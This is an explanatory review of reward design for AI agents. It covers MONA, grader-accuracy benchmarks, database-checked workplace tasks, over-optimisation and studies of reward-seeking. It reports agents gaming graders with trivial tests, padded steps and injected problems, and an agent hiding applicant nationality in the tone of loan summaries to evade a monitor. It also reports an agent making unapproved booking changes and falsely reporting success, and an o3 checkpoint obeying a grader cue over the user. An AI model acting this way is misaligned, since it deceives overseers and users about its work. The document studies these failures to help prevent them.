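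The argument is partly practical and partly about safety. The practical reason is that results are often missing for the tasks where help would be most valuable, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades. A system that learns only from results will get better at whatever gives quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations.

The safety argument is that any measure of results is a proxy that can't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system will find it easier to raise the measure by other means, such as tampering with a sensor. Someone judging each step could refuse to approve such shortcuts, for example when the agent in the kitchen goes to the side table empty-handed because an apple is already there.

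Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training on results will almost always improve a system's performance on a chosen metric, even if the system is made of sensible parts, but that it makes those parts harder to understand. They describe this as the "bitter lesson" of machine vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced structured ones. The progress of reasoning models trained on checked answers is a more recent example. Stuhlmüller and Byun's case for process-based training therefore depends on someone finding methods that are competitive enough to use.

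### MONA: credit that stops at each step

Scoring every step doesn't by itself remove the incentive to game the result. If earlier steps still get credit for later rewards, as in RubricEM and LaMer, an agent can learn to use an early step to set up a trick that earns reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prevent this in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

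Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows it:

ordinary credit = this step's reward + γ × the next step's reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA cuts off the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

MONA credit = this step's immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person, a grader or a written rule, supplies the approval for each step. Approval is an estimate of how much the step improves the chances of success on the whole task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The method splits each rollout into single steps and trains on each as if the attempt ended there. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approved of the steps.

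In one experiment that shows the difference, an agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passes. A grader rates whether each test is correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. This rating serves as the approval and has a tenth of the weight of the code reward. The scores below are invented, and γ is 1.

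| Tests | Rating, weighted | Reward for the code | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the agent for choosing an easy test, whereas with MONA the agent gains nothing by doing so, even though the grader can't detect the problem. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in training. When asked for code to sort a list, the ordinarily trained agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests the researchers had kept back.

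### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

A second experiment measures how much MONA reduces performance. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads an invented loan application and writes a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if not.

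Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicts the label perfectly (accept if Welsh, reject if English) and the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average, while one that uses it can earn 1.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reward | Close to 1 | About 0.4 |
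| Monitor penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of swapping the nationality | Reward falls sharply | Almost none |

The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an English teacher with the same figures had very little disposable income after expenses, and the monitor did not detect the signal in either summary.

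MONA reduced reward by nearly 0.6 points, or almost 30 percentage points of accuracy. All of the lost reward came from using nationality, so the designers wanted this loss. On a task that didn't reward an unwanted strategy, the lost reward might have come from good strategies.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but not that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention it before training.

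Both experiments have only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make cheating easy to find. Results from another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, were inconclusive because agents trained in the ordinary way never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### What the overseer may look at

Approval has to stay independent of what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

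| How the overseer judges a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it could finish the task itself from there | Rejects good steps that it couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Can be wrong about unfamiliar strategies |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may count on a hidden trick to succeed |
| Finishes the task itself and records the result | The agent can steer it into completing a trick |
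| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish for real | Identical to ordinary training |

They tested the fourth option on loan decisions. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

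MONA rules out many of the process rewards that work best elsewhere, because they make approval depend on results. Examples include rewarding a reflection when the retry succeeds, or rewarding a reasoning step by how often attempts from that point succeed. The main attraction of these methods is that nobody has to judge whether a plan is good, and MONA gives up that advantage.

### Can the agent be better than its overseer?

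If an agent learns only what its overseer approves of, the overseer's foresight seems to limit what the agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this. Their example comes from the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

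They reply that judging a step is easier than thinking of it. Suppose an overseer holding a cold apple would usually open another cabinet, and would then complete the task 40% of the time. When asked about each option, it correctly forecasts that it would succeed 60% of the time if it went to the microwave instead. An agent trained on these forecasts goes to the microwave. Imitation can only match the expert, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval equals the expert's true prospects after each step, an agent trained on that approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point.

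The proof assumes perfectly accurate forecasts, but real overseers make mistakes. In a small grid world with controlled errors, inaccurate approval made the agent less reliable unless it could also look a few steps ahead. The agent started cheating again when it looked too far ahead.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the overseer is a trained model. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The table shows percentages of attempts.

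| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its figures but are not a full independent replication. The last row is new, but it provides little evidence about safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has hardly any chance to cheat. The run was also very short, with 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original. Longer training might restore the performance, or it might bring back the cheating. The pilot does suggest that a usable overseer is hard to build, even for a four-by-four board.

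### Plans that merely look promising

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend the method in a blog post also called *MONA*. A reader there asked whether an agent trained this way would learn to take steps that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. They agree that MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look as good as possible, and they note in their paper that this includes manipulating the source of the approval. In the programming experiment, for example, some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long code removed the incentive to do this.

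They answer that single-step tricks are easier to detect and usually do less damage, and that designers can choose steps small enough to judge. They also expect later steps to correct mistakes. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu and an inattentive overseer approves, the overseer can still approve going back at the next step. For everyday computer use, they recommend showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and would prevent many silly errors.

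That reply is more convincing for clicks than for plans. The effect of a wrong click is visible on the next screen, but writing a plan changes nothing in the environment, so its immediate result is no evidence of its quality. A plan or reflection is also a single step, and MONA doesn't cover single steps that are impressive but empty. The reward for such a plan doesn't depend on later success, so it isn't reduced when the task fails, as it would be if training included an outcome reward.

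The method also does not rule out harmful behaviour that spans several steps. A harmful sequence of actions might happen to look best at every step, or an agent might have acquired its own goals and use one step to commit itself to pursuing them later. Training would not reward this, but it might not remove it either. The paper credits the second worry to Richard Ngo's earlier criticism of myopic training.

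Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking and that MONA would usually lower the measured reward. They meant it for agents whose reward hacking people can no longer detect. They imagine an agent, trained to make money, that discovers ransomware. If a scanner penalises malicious code, ordinary training can teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

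### When each side is right

Whether to train on results depends first on how much of the intended goal the check measures. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a surprising move that wins is a good move, and training on an overseer's disapproval of it would only hinder the agent. A profit target measures much less of the goal, because it counts money from ransomware the same as money from sales. The more likely it is that an unexpected success is a hidden failure, the stronger the case for rewarding only steps that someone understands.

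That case also requires an overseer who can recognise a good step before seeing where it leads. This is easy with RLTR's questions, since a comparison of two cities clearly requires data on both. It is much harder to say in advance which line of research will explain why a river is polluted. If the overseer is guessing, training on its approval teaches the agent to match the guesses, and training on even an imperfect check of the result may work better.

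MONA's protection also requires that the harm take several steps, that each step be small enough to judge, and that no information about results leak into the approval. A designer who meets the first two conditions but scores steps by simulated success is doing something close to ordinary training.

Task results that are left out of training can still be used to evaluate it. Li, Hu and Wang tested their planner on questions with known answers, and Farquhar and colleagues held out a set of thorough tests. Without these checks, no one could have ruled out padding as the cause of RLTR's rising completeness scores, and MONA's lower reward would have looked like failure. No such test exists yet for a forecast about the next thirty years, so a designer would have to trust the overseer based on its record with shorter-term questions.

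## How accurate the graders are

Researchers can measure a grader's accuracy before any agent trains on its judgements. They usually compare the grader's scores with people's ratings of the same work. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overall rating shows which of two reports people preferred, but not which mistakes a grader notices. The paper's benchmark, REFLECT, tests graders on faults planted in research agents' work.

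### Planting a known fault

Each test starts with a step from a capable agent's record or a passage from its final report. If a check finds that the text doesn't already contain a particular fault, a language model adds that fault and leaves everything else unchanged. Two annotators then confirm that only the edited version has the fault and that the edit caused no other serious problem. The benchmark has 472 pairs of original and edited text.

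| Where the fault is | Pairs | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | Searching in circles, shallow reflection, ignoring relevant evidence, inventing evidence |
| Tool use | 132 | Wrong tool, dropped constraint, wrong name or number in a call, irrelevant results, citing a source that doesn't support the claim, stating a fact found in no source |
| Final report | 200 | Missing topics, drifting off topic, bad citations, unsupported claims, false claims, poor writing, incoherence |

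A shallow reflection summarises the results so far without identifying a gap or changing the next search. In the river example, the agent might write "these articles give a good overview of the pollution" instead of "these articles stop in 2019, so I need newer measurements".

In the main test, the grader reads each complete version separately and scores it on several general criteria, such as whether the reasoning is coherent. The grader passes only if it gives the original a higher average score than the faulty version. The table shows the pass rates of 14 graders, in percent. "Shallow reflection" is one of the four reasoning faults.

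| Grader | Shallow reflection | All reasoning faults | Tool-use faults | Report faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.5 | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | 32.6 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 30.0 | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
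| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 43.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

Twelve of the 14 graders did worse on reasoning faults than on report faults. Results on tool-use faults were more mixed, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and both Claude models did better on these than on reasoning or report faults. Strong models were not always good at grading reflections. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 6 of the 40 shallow reflections, while GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, caught 23.

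### What a low score means for training

A tie counts as a miss, so a grader can score below 50% without doing worse than chance. Qwen3-32B scored zero on 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both items in most pairs the same score, since random guessing would have got some right.

Ties and reversals have very different effects on training. A tie teaches the agent nothing, while a reversal rewards the faulty version over the sound one. Imagine two graders, each judging 100 pairs:

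| Grader | Right | Tied | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 75 | 0 | +25 |
| B | 45 | 15 | 40 | +5 |

REFLECT would rank grader B higher, but grader A gives the better training signal. Wang, He and colleagues report only the share of right answers, so their results don't show which real graders resemble grader A.

Some of the planted faults are also tiny. One changes "admits" to "admit" in one sentence of a report, and a grader could reasonably give both versions the same score. Others take specialist knowledge to spot, such as a swap of selenate for selenite, two forms of selenium used in fertiliser. Real rollouts usually differ by much more than one step, so a grader that misses these edits might still rank rollouts fairly well. But small differences matter when the rollouts in a group are similar, because GRPO magnifies them.

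The table does not include the graders used in MaR, RubricEM or RLTR, but it does include models related to each. RLTR's grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is about the same size as Qwen3-32B, which caught almost none of the process faults. But RLTR's grader has an easier task, which is to judge whether the agent has made all the necessary tool calls.

### Length, style and empty phrases

Graders can also respond to features unrelated to quality. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports that graders tend to favour longer answers, concrete-sounding detail and text from models like themselves, and that their choice between two answers can depend on which comes first.

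GRPO cancels a grader's bias towards its own model family if every rollout in the group gets the same bonus. It doesn't cancel length bias, because rollouts differ in length, so even a slight bias towards longer plans can give the longer of two equally good plans a higher score.

Favouritism can also return if some rollouts sound more like the grader's model family than others. RubricEM is exposed to this risk because its agent learned to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro and then trained with Gemini 3 Flash as its grader. The survey mentions a related problem, preference leakage, in which a grader favours a model trained on data from a model related to the grader.

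Most of the studies in the survey concern answers to single questions, so they don't show how much an agent could gain by writing a longer plan or a more confident reflection.

In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues showed that graders sometimes marked a response as correct when it contained no answer, even though they were given the reference answer. A response could pass with only a colon, or with only an opening such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers trained a more robust grader by adding examples of responses cut off after the opening and labelled as wrong. Their tests involved final answers, which the grader only had to compare with the reference. An empty reflection may be harder to catch, because there is usually no reference for it.

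### Why process is harder to grade

Grading a process is difficult partly because several different processes can be equally good. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a language model travel agent adding a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. A test could require the agent to open the booking, look up the customer, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. But the test would fail an agent that read the ticket first or skipped an unnecessary lookup. A grader that compares every plan with a single reference plan can make the same mistake.

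The value of a plan also depends on facts the grader may not have. In the apple task, the countertops and the dining tables are both sensible places to search first, and which is faster depends only on the kitchen's layout. Giving the grader the layout wouldn't solve the problem, because the grader might then reward a lucky guess as good planning.

Reflections can be plausible but wrong. Suppose the agent leaves the hot apple on the wrong table and then writes that it should have heated the apple for longer. In ALFWorld, a single command heats the apple completely, but a grader that doesn't know this could give the reflection a high score.

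Some faults only become visible over many steps. *Time to REFLECT* describes an agent investigating whether one gene regulates another in fruit flies. It kept trying to open the same paper on different websites, although the page was inaccessible each time. Any one attempt would have been reasonable, but the repetition was a fault. A grader has to read a long record to find such a fault, but it can easily overlook a single bad step in a record that long.

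### Smaller pieces and explicit criteria

Wang, He and colleagues tested whether graders do better when they read less. For reasoning faults, the grader read the record up to a certain point and scored only the next step. For reports, it scored a single passage. They also compared scores on several criteria with a single overall score. The table gives the percentage of faults caught.

| Grader and scoring | Reasoning, whole attempt | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
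|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, criteria | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4, overall score | 22.9 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, criteria | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall score | 25.0 | 55.7 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, criteria | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, overall score | 0.0 | 34.3 | 14.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, criteria | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
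| Qwen3-8B, overall score | 3.6 | 25.7 | 10.5 | 25.4 |

Every grader was more accurate when judging smaller pieces, often by 20 points or more. This is the largest and most consistent improvement in the study, but the test makes grading easier by pointing the grader to the altered step. During training, a grader would have to score every step, and random errors on sound steps would add noise.

Contrary to the general pattern, Wang, He and colleagues found that graders detected shallow reflection better when they read the whole attempt, because a grader needs to know what the agent overlooked and whether it changed course afterwards. Designers may therefore need to grade reflections differently from individual searches.

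Explicit criteria helped graders with reports but not reliably with reasoning. Part of the benefit could come from having fewer ties, because an average of several scores can take more values than one overall score. For single reasoning steps, criteria made no real difference to the two strongest graders and lowered the accuracy of both Qwen models. Wang, He and colleagues suggest writing criteria for each task instead, as RubricEM already does, but they don't test the suggestion.

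In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) give some indirect evidence for task-specific criteria. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 tool-use tasks, each with its own list of requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each requirement as met or not, and the reward was the share of essential requirements met. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark that also scores agents against criteria, the trained agent met at least three quarters of the criteria on 17.3% of tasks, up from 7.7% before training. The grader was therefore good enough to train on, but they did not measure its accuracy or test whether general criteria would have worked as well.

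### Better-informed graders, panels and trained graders

Graders given reference material can compare an answer against it instead of making an open-ended judgement. In MaR, training with even a 9-billion-parameter grader produced gains when the grader had a list of the required facts. Those gains are evidence about the training results, not the grader's accuracy. For most research plans, nobody can write such a list in advance.

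Comparing two versions side by side also helps graders judge accurately. The most accurate set-ups in REFLECT had the grader reason about both versions before choosing. In GRPO, this quickly takes a lot of compute, because a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders to offset position bias doubles that to 56 comparisons.

Choosing the best of several candidates is harder still. Accuracy fell when the original had to beat four to seven faulty versions at once, especially for process faults. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to win every comparison, but the result suggests that methods that keep only the highest-scoring reflection, as RubricEM does, may keep a faulty one.

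Taking the majority vote of several graders can improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. With three graders that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably share many of their errors, so the majority's accuracy should fall between these two figures.

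Silva and colleagues describe two studies that support this. In one, a panel of models checked other graders' judgements and discarded the doubtful ones, which improved on a single checker by about 8%. In the other, having a model choose among or combine several judgements reduced position bias slightly but left the graders about as biased overall. Discarding doubtful judgements raises accuracy partly by leaving the hardest cases unscored, but those rollouts would still need a reward in training.

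Training can also improve a grader. Silva and colleagues describe a method in which a model writes several judgements of the same answer, each with an explanation, and learns to prefer the better ones. Its explanations then won 62% of comparisons. In another method they describe, a model improved its answers and its judgements together, and its win rate on a test of general answers rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This win rate measures the quality of the answers, so it isn't direct evidence of better grading. Neither result concerns agents' plans or reflections.

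### Checking the database instead: ThinkingBox

For some tasks, a program can check the agent's work without relying on a grader. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduce Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace in which agents handle hotel bookings, insurance claims and similar requests. A second language model plays the customer and gives details when the agent asks for them. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the same database. At the end, a program applies several checks to the records:

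reward = check 1 × check 2 × … × last check

Each check scores 1 or 0, and a single wrong, missing or extra change makes the reward 0. The agent can take any route to the right result. Thirty of the 507 test tasks also need a grader, but only for narrow questions, such as whether the agent tells the customer that a quiet room is subject to availability.

Checking an agent's actions as well as its reply catches failures that look like good service. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a customer who wants to swap a suite in a $1,450 booking for a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, issued a refund and told the customer that everything was done, so a grader that read only the reply would probably have approved.

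They then trained the model with GRPO for 50 steps, using the database checks as the reward. Afterwards, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. These are the results for the whole benchmark, with 20 attempts per task:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed every time | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

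(Li, Ko and colleagues put the share of tasks passed every time before training at 10.93%, which would be about 55 tasks instead of 38, so the two publications may count differently.)

Training made the agent much more consistent but did not extend the range of tasks it could do, which fits the choice of training tasks. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, the researchers kept only the 187 tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Training on these puts little pressure on the model to find solutions to tasks it always fails.

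The trained model's average was slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%, though within the margin of error, and below Claude Opus 5's 66.50%. Unlike the other two models, it was trained on similar tasks as part of this experiment, but it is unclear how similar they were. PyTorchKR points out that the announcement described the benchmark as outside the training distribution, while the notes published with the code made no such claim and described the test tasks as coming from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks.

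The database checks don't measure the quality of a plan. An agent that guesses the right booking gets the same reward as one that looks it up, and GRPO still gives every step of the attempt equal credit. The records can show whether an agent followed some process rules, such as getting the manager's approval, but they usually don't show whether its plan was sound or its reflection honest.

Programs that grade results can also be wrong. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, a project that trains agents to fix software bugs, audited three public collections of training tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix. Developers can find and repair a faulty test, unlike a grader's vague preference for longer plans. Removing such tasks or strengthening their tests improved the trained agents in controlled comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired data solved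 65.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, compared with 62.0% when trained on an unrepaired collection.

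## How agents learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task

A grader that is fairly accurate before training can become much less accurate during it, because the agent keeps changing what it writes. Suppose a grader slightly overrates plans with numbered lists. This hardly matters while only one plan in twenty has such a list. But those plans get higher advantages than they should, so training makes them more common, until nearly every plan has a list and an inflated score.

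An agent can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task without knowing the grader exists, because training strengthens whatever scored well. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, even when users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model can have either problem without the other. For example, a coding model can learn to skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

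### Over-optimisation

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

On this account, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls. Noise tends to cancel out over many rollouts, but a bias pushes the updates in the same direction every time.

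Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. Then they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. At first both scores rose. Later the large model's score peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed this curve:

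improvement = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the improvement peaks at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Training past the peak undoes earlier progress, even though the reward still looks good.

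### Padding, merging and skipping steps

When a reward depends on individual steps, a model can also game it by changing how many steps it writes. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained with a step-level reward model produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes similar results in several studies of mathematics. Some models added many correct but pointless steps and others wrote extremely few steps, but neither change led to more right answers.

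The reward formula influences which of these a model learns. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps. If a solution has four steps and one is wrong, this part of the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model adds 16 correct steps by breaking up a simple calculation, this part rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the mistake is still there. Another version of the reward divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.25 in a four-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. Models learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

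In a third, more damaging exploit, models appended another problem to their response, and the grader evaluated that problem instead of the real one. The grader gave perfect scores while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that wrote no real solution steps. The reward model scored text in order, without seeing what came next, so it gave high scores to a meaningless opening. In a separate run with doubled process rewards, both reward and accuracy collapsed at step 365. Graders that score a plan before the agent acts could have the same weakness, since a promising plan scores well even if the agent never carries it out.

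*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reduced the problem with two changes, called Clip and Delta. Clip limits how much the model can gain by exploiting the reward model. Delta bounds the total reward, so extra steps can't increase it indefinitely.

### When a stronger grader disagrees

Step-level reward models are usually trained on labelled solutions, but many newer systems grade answers with a general language model and a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether these graders can be exploited too. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the model's answers with the same rubrics, but the panel's grades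 were not used in training.

Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. If the grader credits 20 new criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the share is 65%.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
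| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, most of the new credit was undeserved. On HealthBench, which uses its own rubrics, the model's score for medical answers peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the final checkpoint. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker grader to about the same extent.

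*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same divergence with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers during training, and every 20 steps both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model on separate test questions. On difficult medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Sonnet's score had fallen, while GPT-4o-mini's had climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

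Sonnet's score is also an imperfect measure of quality. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain why its score started falling while the other score rose, but Sonnet's errors could change as the model's writing changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers and found that late in training they had become much less varied and more like templates.

### Evidence about plans and reflections

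Both rubric experiments graded answers to questions, so extending their results to plans or reflections is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from Zhao, Cao and Hu's film-editing agent, whose step scores kept rising under a fixed process weight while its outcome scores fell. Rewarding an agent's own progress estimates also backfired for Ma and colleagues' smaller model on ALFWorld, but that experiment had no grader.

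The types of error that Mahmoud and colleagues found would apply naturally to plans. They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three roughly equal groups:

| Error by the training grader | Share | How it might affect a plan for the apple task |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The plan must include heating and delivery, but only mentions delivery |
| Treats something unstated as if it were stated | 34.6% | The grader assumes that "prepare the apple" means using the microwave |
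| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The plan discusses kitchens but not where to search |

The examples in the last column are invented. The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar for both graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other grader. This suggests that a better grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that judged tool calls in RLTR. In 37.1% of its judgements on medical answers, it credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. Tool calls may be easier to judge, but if the model gave undeserved credit that often, an agent would have many errors to exploit.

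### Why ordinary tests can't reveal reward-seeking

In all these experiments, a model could exploit its grader without having any concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe behaviour that is harder to explain this way. They asked a late checkpoint of an OpenAI o3 training run for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the user's request and answered 4.

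Satisfying the grader usually doesn't conflict with doing the task. Two agents in the kitchen might both deliver a hot apple, one because the user asked for it and the other because it thinks the grader checks for one. If the grader works properly, both agents do the same thing and get the same reward. Adding more tasks doesn't distinguish them unless the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

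A model can act on a belief without writing it down, so reading an agent's chain of thought doesn't establish whether it is trying to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Stating a made-up grader preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably either, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, the model's choice looked loyal to users, but it said it should follow their preferences because the graders would reward that.

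### Training models on opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world, then trained the model under test to predict them. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on that information, so the model under test had no example to copy.

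Some of the documents were about a harmless choice in Python, between a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) and an ordinary loop. Teaching the model only that the grader prefers comprehensions would be ambiguous, because it might infer that users prefer them too. One copy of the model therefore learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

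grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

The rates in this table are invented:

| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Ignores both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

They repeated this with choices about quotation marks and error handling, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of users. They used about 9,200 documents for each pair of opposing beliefs, half for each belief.

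To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training, since that version leaned more towards users than the original model did. That explanation is plausible, but the method still doesn't always identify what a model was trained to do.

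### Results from o3 and two reward hackers

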